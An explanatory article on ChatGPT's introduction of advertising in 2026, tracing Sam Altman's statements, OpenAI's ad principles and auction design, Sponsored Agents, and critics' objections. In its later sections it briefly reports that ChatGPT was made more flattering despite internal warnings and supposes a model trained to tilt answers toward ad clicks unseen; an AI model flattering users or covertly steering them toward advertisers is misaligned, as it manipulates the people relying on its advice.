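# Advertising in ChatGPT: OpenAI's decision and Sam Altman's changing statements

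## From "last resort" to launch: what Altman said and what OpenAI did

OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022 and began showing ads in it to users in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said for years that he disliked ads, and in 2024 he called them a last resort. By the end of August 2026, OpenAI was reporting ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

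### Who pays for ChatGPT

ChatGPT carries ads in its free version and in Go, its cheapest subscription. The more expensive plans (Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise) have none. Free and Go users can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Go began as a trial in India in August 2025, at 399 rupees a month, according to Willison's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It reached the US at $8 a month on 16 January 2026, the same day OpenAI announced the ads.

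According to *Putting ads in AI*, by the venture capital firm a16z, only 5 to 10% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users pay for it, which leaves at least 720 million who pay nothing. An extra visitor costs most websites almost nothing, but a chatbot has to compute every answer from scratch on expensive chips, so its costs grow with its audience.

OpenAI has been losing money heavily. *OpenAI's CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It 'Last Resort'* (Abdullahi, 2024) gave a projection of more than $5 billion in expenses for 2024. *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, by the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), put the company's cash burn in 2025 at about $8 billion. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by the news site The Information, that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. These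 figures measure expenses, cash burn and losses respectively, so they don't form a trend. Altman has also spoken of spending commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for data centers, according to *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (Tubefilter, 2026).

### 2023 and 2024: "I wouldn't say never"

Two senators asked Altman about ads at a hearing on AI regulation on 16 May 2023, transcribed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Senator Jon Ossoff warned him that companies whose revenue depends on screen time design their products to hold people's attention, including children's. Altman replied that OpenAI did not. He said it was so short of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, that "the less people use our products, the better". He added that OpenAI was "not an advertising-based model", so it did not want to push people to use ChatGPT more.

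Soon afterwards, Senator Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads to give its investors a return. "I wouldn't say never," Altman said. He added that there might be people OpenAI wanted to serve for whom "there's no other model that works", but that he really liked having subscriptions.

He gave a fuller answer on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024. "I kind of hate ads just as an aesthetic choice," he says in the podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. Most of his answer was about trust, though that phrase is often quoted alone. Altman liked that users pay for ChatGPT and know that advertisers have not influenced what it tells them. He described a "dystopic" alternative in which ChatGPT answers a question by suggesting a product to buy or a holiday destination. But he conceded that he was "sure there's an ad unit that makes sense" for large language models (the kind of AI system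 behind ChatGPT), and sure that OpenAI could find an unbiased way to take a share of purchases.

Fridman then asked whether the existing business could last. Altman thought OpenAI could build a great business that paid for its computing without ads. When Fridman said he would not want to rule out ads completely, Altman said he wasn't ruling them out either, but that he had "a bias against them".

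Two months later, in a talk at Harvard, Altman made the remarks that journalists have quoted ever since. Some reports misdate the talk. Tubefilter puts it in October 2024, and Abdullahi, writing that December, called it recent. But Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* says Altman spoke in the university's Memorial Church on 1 May, and a listing of the recording, Start Here's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University*, gives the same date. A New York Times essay reprinted as DT Next's *For whose sake* also places the comments on ads in that church. The mistake matters a little because an October date would put "last resort" only weeks before OpenAI's finance chief discussed ads in public.

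At Harvard, Altman said he disliked ads and explained why. Ads had given the early internet a business model, he said, but they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service. A company funded by subscriptions earns money by satisfying its users, and selling ads gives it a reason to steer them towards advertisers as well. He found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", and SmarterX, a company that blogs about AI, quotes him as saying next, "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us." Tubefilter reports that he planned for rich people to keep paying so that others could use ChatGPT free.

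Altman was answering someone who had asked whether OpenAI might take ads to widen access, according to *Ads might be coming to ChatGPT*, a copy of a TechCrunch report on techcom.pages.dev. He did not rule it out.

By the end of 2024, OpenAI had hired people who could build an ad business. The same report names one prominent hire, Shivakumar Venkataraman, formerly of Google, and Abdullahi mentions advertising experts from Google and Meta. In December, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told the Financial Times that OpenAI would be "thoughtful about when and where" it introduced ads. Tech.co's *Are Ads Coming to ChatGPT?* recounts that she pointed out that Kevin Weil, then in charge of product, had come from Instagram and knew how to introduce them. She then clarified that OpenAI had "no active plans" for ads. The newspaper's unnamed sources described the executives as divided and Altman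 as "warming up to the idea".

### 2025: Instagram, hotels and a new head of applications

In March 2025 the business analyst Ben Thompson argued to Altman that a company hoping to serve billions of people would have to sell advertising. "I hope not. I'm not opposed," Altman replied in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He said he would rather charge a lot for an automated software engineer than make "some number of dimes with an advertising based model". Thompson countered that most people will not pay for productivity software even when it is worth the money, and that people type so much about themselves into a chatbot that even crude ads would be well targeted. He thought OpenAI was already late in selling ads.

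Altman said people were using Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that compiles reports from the web, to choose things to buy. He suggested that OpenAI might instead take a fee of around 2% on those purchases and never accept money to change what it recommended. He thought there might also be "a tasteful way" to do ads, but he ranked plenty of other ideas higher.

Two other remarks in that interview suggested ads were more likely than Altman acknowledged. Asked which would be worth more in five years, a site with a billion daily users or the best AI model, he chose the site. He also said the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese rival that gave away a strong model, had persuaded him to put better models in ChatGPT's free tier. Both choices meant more people would use more computing without paying for it.

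Two months later OpenAI announced that Fidji Simo would join as CEO of Applications. At Facebook she had led the team that made money from mobile users and filled the News Feed with ads, according to Analytics India Magazine. While she was chief executive of Instacart, the grocery delivery company, its ad business grew to 5,500 brands. She had extensive experience in advertising, though her role at OpenAI covered much more than that.

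Altman's tone had softened by mid-2025. On OpenAI's podcast, he said of advertising, "I'm not totally against it," according to Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot*. He liked the ads on Instagram, and thought a ChatGPT version would "take a lot of care to get right". Barchart's *Sam Altman is open to ads on ChatGPT* quotes him saying on the same podcast that it would be a "trust-destroying" moment if OpenAI changed the text of an answer according to who paid more. Later in 2025, after OpenAI launched Pulse, a daily briefing feature, he told reporters that the company approached ads "with great caution".

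Altman spoke most warmly about advertising in October. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he told Thompson that Instagram's ads had shown him things he would never have found otherwise, and had made him think "maybe ads don't always suck". Until then he had seen internet advertising as "sort of like a tax". He now believed there was probably "some cool ad product" that would leave the user better off, though he did not yet know what it was. He had handed product decisions to Simo.

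On 17 October, on stage with the economist Tyler Cowen, Altman returned to the argument he had made at Harvard. "Ads on a Google search are dependent on Google doing badly," he says in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. If Google gave the best answer, he argued, nobody would have a reason to buy a place above it. Using hotels as an example, he said that taking money to list a worse hotel above a better one would probably be "catastrophic" for people's relationship with ChatGPT, but that showing the best hotel and collecting the same fee whichever one the user booked would probably be fine.

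When Cowen asked directly about ads, Altman said he expected OpenAI to try them at some point but did not think they were its biggest revenue opportunity. He said he had no idea what an ad would look like on the page, and added, "I'm really good about not doing the things I don't want to do."

Others at the company had gone further than that suggests and were already forecasting revenue from people who don't subscribe. Search Engine Land reported the same month that an internal document forecast $1 billion in 2026 from "free user monetization". The publication took the phrase to mean ads, but it could also cover the purchase fees Altman preferred, so the document does not prove that OpenAI had already settled on advertising.

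### 2026: the launch and the money

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over competition, chiefly from Google, and told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT, Axios reported. OpenAI announced the ads on 16 January 2026, along with five principles for how they would work. Altman explained on X that day that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay". He also promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to the text reproduced in afaqs!'s *OpenAI to test ads on ChatGPT’s free and Go tiers*. He again mentioned Instagram's ads as a kind he likes, according to Mathrubhumi's *ChatGPT free access ending*.

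The test began on 9 February. By then Altman was defending it against Anthropic, a rival AI company that had promised to stay ad-free, and repeating his point about people who cannot or will not pay, as PPC Land's *Sam Altman calls Anthropic’s Super Bowl ads dishonest in live interview* reports.

OpenAI initially asked advertisers for about $60 per thousand views, which Tubefilter, citing The Information, put at triple Meta's average. By late June the price had fallen to $25, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026), which reported the drop alongside a figure of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030. A lower price need not mean lower revenue, since OpenAI was also opening the system to far more buyers. In May it introduced Ads Manager, which lets businesses buy ads without going through a sales team.

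On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ads had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so this was about $83 million a month, and OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion from ads. The ads were available in more than 40 countries and had tens of thousands of advertisers, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. Most campaigns had moved from paying by the view to paying by the click or bidding for outcomes such as a purchase. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) gave a weekly audience of 1.2 billion and introduced a more visual format. Later that month, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reported that the program was in 89 countries.

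This is quick growth for a business under seven months old, but it looks more ordinary against OpenAI's own hopes. The internal document projected $1 billion from free-tier users in 2026, and a source close to the company told the Financial Times in January to expect "low billions" from ads that year, as Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) noted. Even if ads had earned at August's rate from the first day, they would bring in only about $890 million by the end of December, so even the lower target needed strong growth in the autumn. The August rate equals roughly a dollar a year per weekly user, compared with the $96 a year a US Go subscriber pays, and about a fourteenth of the loss projected for 2026.

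### Did Altman reverse himself?

Many commentators see the January decision as a reversal. Analytics India Magazine called it a "stark reversal", and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wrote that the company appeared to have reversed course. Altman's changing tone supports this view, since he hated ads in 2024 but loved some of them by October 2025. He had also predicted to Fridman that OpenAI could pay for its computing without ads, but it was selling them less than two years later. The Harvard plan, in which richer customers would pay for everyone else, was also replaced by one in which advertisers pay a share.

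The problem with this reading is that Altman made no promise to keep ads out of ChatGPT. He repeatedly left open the possibility of ads, in the Senate, with Fridman, at Harvard and with Thompson, well before any launch was in sight. Some versions of the charge also rely on quotations taken out of context. The NYU center says he hates the mixture of ads and AI as "an aesthetic choice", but he said that to Fridman about ads in general, moments before predicting that some form of ad would suit chatbots.

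The other reading is that Altman meant what he said in 2023. He told Booker that he might turn to ads if there were people OpenAI wanted to reach and no other way to pay for it. In his January 2026 post he described something close to that condition: people who want a lot of AI and won't pay. His remarks at Harvard were also about wider access. Nine in ten users were paying nothing and OpenAI was losing billions, so he might understandably have thought it was time for ads.

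But "no other model that works" is a strong condition, and there is little evidence that OpenAI met it. In March 2025, Altman had listed several ideas he preferred to ads. One of them, a fee on purchases, had only started that autumn, and three months was hardly long enough to find out whether it would make money. OpenAI also shows the ads to Go subscribers, who already pay. By August it was describing advertising as "one pillar" of its business beside subscriptions and sales to companies, a description that doesn't fit a last resort. The early hiring is weaker evidence than it might seem, since a company can sensibly prepare for something it hopes to avoid.

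Judging by the quotations, Altman kept the option of advertising open throughout but changed his mind about how unwelcome it was. The weak part of his defence is the claim that OpenAI turned to ads only when nothing else would work.

Altman's misalignment argument is more interesting than the question of his consistency because it was a claim about how ads work, not about his tastes. He did not take it back in any of his 2025 interviews, and he repeated it to Cowen three months before the announcement. But by then he had narrowed it to the danger that somebody could pay to change an answer, which his January promise addresses. He had made a broader argument to Ossoff, that without ads OpenAI had no reason to want people to spend longer on ChatGPT. A promise about answers doesn't remove that incentive, since more conversations mean more places to put an ad.

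His liking for Instagram does not fully support the argument either. Instagram's ads show people things they were not looking for, and they don't compete with an answer above them. OpenAI put its first ads below ChatGPT's answers and chose them based on what the user had just asked, which is much closer to Google search. If ChatGPT has already named the best hotel, some other hotel has the most reason to pay for the space below, which is the problem with search ads that Altman described to Cowen.

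## OpenAI's case for ads and the rules it set

OpenAI argues that ads let it give non-paying users more access to its AI, and that the ads don't harm users because they are kept separate from ChatGPT's answers. The company published five principles for its ads in January 2026 and more specific rules when it began testing them in February.

### The argument from access

Fidji Simo's announcement of 16 January opened with an argument about fairness. She wrote that AI is becoming a "personal super-assistant" and that who gets to use it "will shape whether AI expands opportunity or reinforces the same divides". AIChief, a site covering AI, quotes Altman making the same point in February in a reply to Anthropic's Super Bowl ads. He accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to "rich people" and wrote that OpenAI was committed to free access because "access creates agency". He added that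 more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in the whole US.

OpenAI needs a way to pay for wide access to ChatGPT. Fortune called running the most advanced models "brutally expensive", and most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Under the plan Altman described at Harvard, subscribers would cover the cost for everyone. But each free user would still be an expense, so OpenAI would have a reason to keep the free version limited and push people to upgrade. Ads bring in money from free users, which gives OpenAI a reason to raise the limits. Simo promised "fewer usage limits" for this reason, and this argument is probably the most persuasive part of the case for ads.

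OpenAI hired David Dugan from Meta to run its ad sales, The Next Web (2026) reported. Dugan thinks ChatGPT's audience is unusually valuable to advertisers. At the Cannes advertising festival in June, he said that about 20% of the questions people ask ChatGPT have direct commercial intent, according to the trade publication AdExchanger. He saw promise in many of the others too. Someone who asks when to take the family to the Alps, for example, may soon need a hotel.

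Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives OpenAI's ad revenue goal for the year as $2.5 billion, or about $2 for each weekly user. That amount supports only a modest claim, such as OpenAI's own statement that ads "help fund" the free service.

The last step in OpenAI's argument is that an ad does no harm if it leaves the answer alone. In the example from Simo's post, a user asks for Mexican dinner party recipes, and ChatGPT supplies them with an ad for hot sauce underneath. If ChatGPT would have given the same recipes without the ad, the user loses a moment's attention and can ignore the hot sauce. Simo went further and argued that good ads help people find products and help small businesses compete with large ones. AIChief quotes Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, as saying that "ads done right can be additive to a product experience", though he said that getting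 there would take time.

Hot sauce is an easy example, though, because it costs little and doesn't compete with the recipe. Someone comparing loans has more to lose from a persuasive ad, even if the answer above it is honest. An ad can also do harm because of the data the company used to choose it, such as a remark the user made last month. OpenAI therefore needed to make promises about data and incentives, as well as about answers.

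### The five principles

The first principle is headed mission alignment. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits everyone. The company promises that its advertising will always support that mission and make AI more accessible. This promise states a purpose, and it is hard to see what would break it. It doesn't require OpenAI to spend the ad money on the free tier or to keep that tier at any particular standard.

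The principle of answer independence is much more definite. Under it, ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", OpenAI optimizes answers for what is most helpful, and ads are kept separate and labeled. OpenAI's later help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, adds that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" a response. An advertiser who paid to have ChatGPT praise its hotel would clearly break the rule. The principle protects less against OpenAI's own commercial interests. For example, the company also planned to earn fees on purchases, and these fees are not ads. The promise to optimize for helpfulness should cover such cases, but whether it does depends on how OpenAI measures helpfulness.

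Under its conversation privacy rule, OpenAI promises to keep chats private from advertisers and never to sell users' data to them. The rule doesn't limit what OpenAI's own ads system may read, and that system has to read the conversation to find a matching ad. An advertiser can therefore benefit from a chat without seeing it. It can also learn a little from a click. For example, a company that asks to appear in conversations about moving house can guess that someone who clicks its ad may be moving.

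Under the "Choice and control" rule, users can turn off personalization, which selects ads using what OpenAI knows about them, such as past chats. They can also clear the data used for ads. Users who turn personalization off still see ads, but these are based only on the current chat. OpenAI also promises that there will always be a way to avoid ads, "including a paid tier that's ad-free", but it doesn't commit to a price.

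The fifth principle, long-term value, addresses a worry Senator Ossoff raised in 2023 about products built to hold people's attention. "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," Simo wrote, adding that user trust and experience came before revenue. But a company could avoid optimizing for time spent and still try to increase the number of conversations or daily visits. OpenAI also gave no rule for weighing revenue against trust.

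The principles are OpenAI's promises about its own conduct, and it seems to hold some more firmly than others. At the launch it listed what "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users. The list omitted the pledge about time spent, although the help page still repeats it.

### The rules at launch

OpenAI set out the working rules on 9 February in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It would show ads below ChatGPT's answers, label them "sponsored" and visually separate them from the answers. Users could dismiss an ad or ask why they were seeing it.

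The ban on ads for under-18s covers users who say they are under 18 and those whose behavior suggests they are. According to OpenAI's help page, a model estimates age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person uses it and the general subjects they discuss. A teenager who gives a false age and writes like an adult could still see ads. The February test included only logged-in users, but the page now also mentions ads for people who haven't logged in. OpenAI has no account to check for these people, so as a safeguard it shows them only ads suitable for all ages.

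The sensitive-topic exclusion bars ads from appearing "near sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". OpenAI introduced this as a rule for the test rather than a principle, and said it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature". The rule was still in force in the autumn. It is hard to apply because people rarely say that a subject is sensitive. Someone asking about a good mattress, for example, may have back pain or be going through a divorce. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asked how a language model could reliably tell which of billions of personal questions count as sensitive.

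OpenAI bans political ads altogether. Health and financial companies can advertise if they meet its criteria, but their ads can't appear alongside conversations about a user's own health or other sensitive matters.

Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views or clicks. OpenAI says it never gives them users' chats, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses.

People on the free tier can refuse ads, but they then get fewer messages a day and may now also lose tools such as image generation and deep research. That is a realistic option for somebody who asks a few questions a week, but a poor choice for the heavy free users whom the access argument is supposed to help. OpenAI's rules don't extend the option to Go, although Axios reported at the launch that they did. A Go subscriber who doesn't want ads has to move down to Free and opt out, or move up to Plus.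 Temporary Chats, which don't use or update ChatGPT's memory, have no ads.

### How the system chooses an ad

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI published a technical account titled *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. An ad stack is the chain of software that picks and delivers an ad. EconoTimes summarized the steps.

The system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The embedding of "How do I keep my tent dry?" would be close to that of an ad for waterproof groundsheets, even though the two share hardly any words. The system then looks for ads whose embeddings are close to the conversation's, using an approximate index that finds most of the close matches quickly without checking every ad.

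Next, a language model that OpenAI has trained further for the task interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the model as an "orchestrator" that works out what someone wants over several turns. This helps because a person may mention a budget in one message and a destination three messages later. Advertisers can also supply "context hints" that describe the conversations where they want their ads to appear. *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, says these hints guide the matching but don't guarantee a result.

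The candidate ads then go through checks for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates. An auction picks from the remaining ads and sets the price, and the language model controls neither the selection nor the price.

OpenAI calls this a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Advertisers bid the most they would pay, for a click in this example, and the system adjusts each bid for how well the ad fits. The guide gives no formula, but the usual method is to multiply the bid by a relevance score and choose the highest result. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, for a user planning a weekend's hiking:

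| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outdoor shop | $3.00 | 0.8 | 2.40 |
| Car rental company | $5.00 | 0.4 | 2.00 |
| Coffee brand | $4.00 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

The outdoor shop wins despite having the lowest bid. It pays only enough to match the runner-up's score of 2.00, which is 2.00 ÷ 0.8, or $2.50 a click. The auction is called "second-price" because the winner's price is based on the runner-up's score. This gives advertisers a reason to bid what a click is worth to them, since their bid affects whether they win but not how much they pay.

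A less relevant ad can still win if its advertiser bids enough. If the car rental company raised its bid to $7, its score would be 2.80 and it would win, paying $6 a click (2.40 ÷ 0.4). In February OpenAI had said that when several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant one first. Its help page now names bids as well as relevance. A relevant ad can also be for a mediocre product, since a mediocre hotel in the right town at the right price still fits the conversation.

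After the auction, a last check can block an ad that looks inappropriate or arrives too late. A separate model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now change an ad's headlines, resize its images, adjust its link and translate its text to make it more relevant. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can also bid through Magnite's and PubMatic's software, with OpenAI's ads system still in control.

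### Where the ads system and the answer part ways

The ads system runs on different services, models and code from the system that writes ChatGPT's replies, so a fault in the ads system doesn't delay an answer. The separation also supports answer independence. The ads system receives information about the conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, but by default ChatGPT doesn't receive the ad shown below its answer, so it can't adjust its wording to suit that advertiser.

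The one deliberate exception is the "Ask ChatGPT" option on an ad, which shares the ad with the chatbot so that it can answer the user's questions about it. OpenAI says advertisers have no influence over those answers. If the user lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, it can bring up the discussion again later.

This design is good protection against an advertiser buying its way into a particular answer, but it doesn't control how OpenAI trains the model. If OpenAI rewarded the model for answers that lead to more ad clicks, the model could learn to give them without seeing a single ad. Using separate code for ads when the model answers wouldn't prevent that. Prevention would depend on OpenAI keeping its promise to optimize for helpfulness, which outsiders can't verify from a diagram of the ads system.

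### Ads during image generation

The first rule OpenAI relaxed was that ads go below answers. On 5 October it announced a US test of a visual format that shows several pictures from one advertiser while ChatGPT generates an image. The pictures disappear when the user's image is ready. OpenAI labels the ad and keeps it separate from the generated image. Advertisers could use the format in an open beta from 26 October, according to OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*.

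The wait for an image to generate is a natural place for an ad, and the ad should not change the image. But ads have become harder for free users to avoid. Those who refuse ads may lose image generation altogether, so making images without ads can require an upgrade to Plus or Pro.

With the new format, OpenAI described guardrails that assess whether a conversation is suitable for any advertising. They help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable, sensitive, or otherwise unsuitable contexts", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). This covers more than a list of subjects would. For example, a request for a picture of a dog may come from someone whose dog died that morning, which a rule about vulnerability might catch even if a rule about topics missed it. To apply such a rule, the system must look for signs of distress in what people write, and "helping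 keep" ads out is a weaker assurance than a ban.

### Sponsored Agents

Simo had hinted in January that users would soon be able to ask an ad questions directly. In September, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. These are chatbots paid for by businesses, which users can open inside ChatGPT by clicking an ad. Users can ask about a product's specifications or uses, then go to the company's website. Choi (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that the test involves some US advertisers and that OpenAI clearly labels the conversation as advertising. OpenAI also keeps it separate from ChatGPT's independent answers and from the user's earlier chat. Under OpenAI's general rule for messages to advertisers, the business sees only what the user sends it directly.

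There are good reasons to want this. A bootmaker's agent may know which sizes run narrow. The user has chosen to click, and people already understand that a shop assistant works for the shop.

An advertiser's agent is still a hard case for answer independence because the user is talking to a business's assistant inside ChatGPT. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT which boots suit wide feet and gets three recommendations. An ad for a fourth brand appears below, and the user opens its agent and asks whether its boots are better than those three. The agent's reply isn't supposed to be independent, as ChatGPT's answer was. OpenAI has still kept its promise as worded, because the promise covers "the answers ChatGPT gives you" and the agent isn't ChatGPT.

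The promise was meant to let people trust what they read in the chat. Layout does much to help users tell an ordinary ad, such as a picture with a logo, from an answer. A Sponsored Agent is harder to tell apart because it replies in sentences, takes follow-up questions and can respond to each objection as the user raises it. Its label therefore has to remind the user throughout the conversation that the agent represents the advertiser. Even a user who understands this while typing might forget a week later whether ChatGPT or the Sponsored Agent told her that a pair of boots was waterproof.

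None of the five principles covers how a Sponsored Agent must treat its users. They don't require it to tell users when a rival's product would suit them better, or to send them back to ChatGPT for an independent opinion. A Sponsored Agent also comes close to the "dystopic" chatbot that Altman had described to Fridman. The differences are that users consent to it and that it is labelled, and the defence of the format depends on both.

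## The critics' case and OpenAI's replies

Several critics accept that OpenAI's launch rules were reasonable. They object to what advertising may do to the company over time, to the use of unusually private conversations for advertising, and to the lack of anyone to enforce the rules. Anthropic goes further and argues that its own assistant should have no advertisers.

### Will advertisers come first in the end?

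In 1998, two years before Google began selling ads, Stanford graduate students Sergey Brin and Larry Page described their new search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". For example, one of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that sold ads to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to those companies.

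Critics of ad-funded AI cite this precedent because Brin and Page saw the danger clearly and built an advertising business anyway. But Google's history supports a narrower warning than Brin and Page gave, which is that a company can make its product worse with ads even if it refuses to sell its answers. Google labeled its ads and kept them apart from its ordinary results. The ads still grew, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* describes them as noticeably more intrusive than they used to be.

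The journalist John Battelle saw a familiar pattern a day after the launch. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), he thought the ads looked "harmless enough", as Google's had 25 years earlier and Facebook's in 2012, but he expected the eventual system to make Instagram's "look tame". He noted that OpenAI had promised that ads wouldn't affect answers but had reserved the right to add "formats, objectives and buying models". He was right about the formats, since OpenAI announced Sponsored Agents and ads during image generation within eight months. But the right to add formats doesn't allow OpenAI to sell answers, and the company hasn't withdrawn its promise that ads won't affect them.

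Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day the ads test began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Hitzig doesn't think ads are wrong in themselves, and she expected the first version to follow OpenAI's principles. She doubted that later versions would, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited the precedent of Facebook, which early on promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies.

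Altman's best reply is that selling answers would be bad business. In February, he wrote about ads inserted into ChatGPT's replies, "We are not stupid and we know our users would reject that," according to Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*. This is a fair answer to the crudest version of the objection. OpenAI also sells subscriptions and business services, and a scandal over paid recommendations could cost it more than the ads bring in.

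But users can only reject bias they notice. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that they can't inspect how OpenAI trains its models, so they couldn't tell whether answers had tilted slightly towards one product. Users may also put up with a lot of advertising. In *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, a survey by the market research firm Forrester, 83% of 409 users said they would keep using a free tier with ads. If that is right, OpenAI could add many more ads before many people left.

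This pressure has other sources besides ads. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was already optimizing for engagement, and had made ChatGPT more flattering despite internal warnings. A subscription business also benefits when customers keep coming back. Ads give OpenAI another reason to encourage this, and its plan to sell shares to the public adds pressure to grow fast. So Altman's reply addresses the fear of a sudden betrayal that users would notice, but is much less convincing about the slow drift that Hitzig and Battelle expect.

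### What people tell a chatbot

Hitzig wrote that ChatGPT's users had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". They had told the chatbot about their medical fears, troubled relationships and beliefs about God, partly because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda". She fears that OpenAI could use this archive to manipulate them.

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, worried about emotional attachment as well as data. In a letter to Altman that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in January, he wrote that some people use chatbots for companionship, so a company could make a sales pitch feel like a friend's recommendation or time it for when the user was upset. The NYU center argues that because millions of people use chatbots to make decisions and for emotional support, commercial bias in the answers could distort advice on their health, finances or relationships.

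Ads may do harm even when the subject isn't obviously sensitive. In the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026), information systems lecturer Raffaele Ciriello imagines one user asking how to wind down after a stressful day and seeing an ad for alcohol delivery, and another asking for weekend ideas and getting a gambling promotion. He was writing in January, before OpenAI had given details of which products it would accept. Banning alcohol and gambling ads would deal with his examples, but not with his broader point that an ad beside personal advice, at the moment of decision, probably persuades people more than the same ad in a social media feed.

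OpenAI replies that advertisers never see the chats, that it keeps ads away from sensitive subjects and that users can turn personalization off. But a conversation usually reveals more than a search, even though people have always typed embarrassing things into search boxes. Someone who searches for cheap flights to Leeds doesn't tell Google that he is going to his father's funeral, or that the two hadn't spoken for years. He might well tell ChatGPT, because he also wants help with what to say there.

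Under OpenAI's rules, the airline won't learn about the funeral, which is a real protection that critics sometimes overlook. But Hitzig worries mostly about persuasion, which doesn't depend on what the advertiser knows. The sensitive-topic exclusion should help here, provided the system recognizes that a request about flights has become a conversation about grief.

Markey also asked whether someone who talks to ChatGPT during a crisis might later see ads informed by that conversation in a harmless chat about something else. He called this "not only possible but predictable" and thought nothing in the January announcement would prevent it. A rule about where ads appear doesn't settle this concern, which is about what the system retains from earlier chats. Users can prevent such ads by turning personalization off, but a person in a crisis is unlikely to be thinking about ad settings.

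Hitzig also proposed what OpenAI could do instead. She rejects the choice between showing ads to people who can't pay and giving them nothing, and she offers three ideas:

- OpenAI could use profits from one group of customers, such as businesses, to pay for another.
- If it does run ads, it could accept binding oversight of how it uses people's data, "not a blog post of principles".
- It could put users' data under the control of an independent trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. The Decoder says she takes Swiss cooperatives as a model.

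Only the subsidy would replace the money from ads. It resembles the plan Altman described at Harvard, but OpenAI had no overall profit to share out, so it would have to charge businesses more or offer less for free. The other two ideas, binding oversight and a data trust, are ways of running ads more safely. Gizmodo's *OpenAI researcher quits, warns its unprecedented 'archive of human candor' is dangerous* casts doubt on oversight because Meta set up an Oversight Board and then, in Gizmodo's view, routinely ignored it. That is a better reason to insist that oversight be binding, as Hitzig did, than to give up on it. SiliconANGLE thought the data trust might be wishful thinking, and the trust would certainly require OpenAI to give up control of very valuable data.

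### Who enforces the rules

OpenAI wrote its own rules for ads and can rewrite them. Ciriello calls the commitments vague and "easily reinterpreted", and asks who decides where health ends and ordinary life begins. He expects the rules to weaken once OpenAI depends on ad money, as he says social media companies' rules did. His evidence includes the "Facebook files", which revealed that Meta knew its platforms were harming teenagers but resisted changes that threatened ad revenue. He wants regulators to be able to punish serious breaches, even with shutdowns. He also wants at least one good publicly funded AI system, and points to Apertus, an ad-free system that Swiss universities developed.

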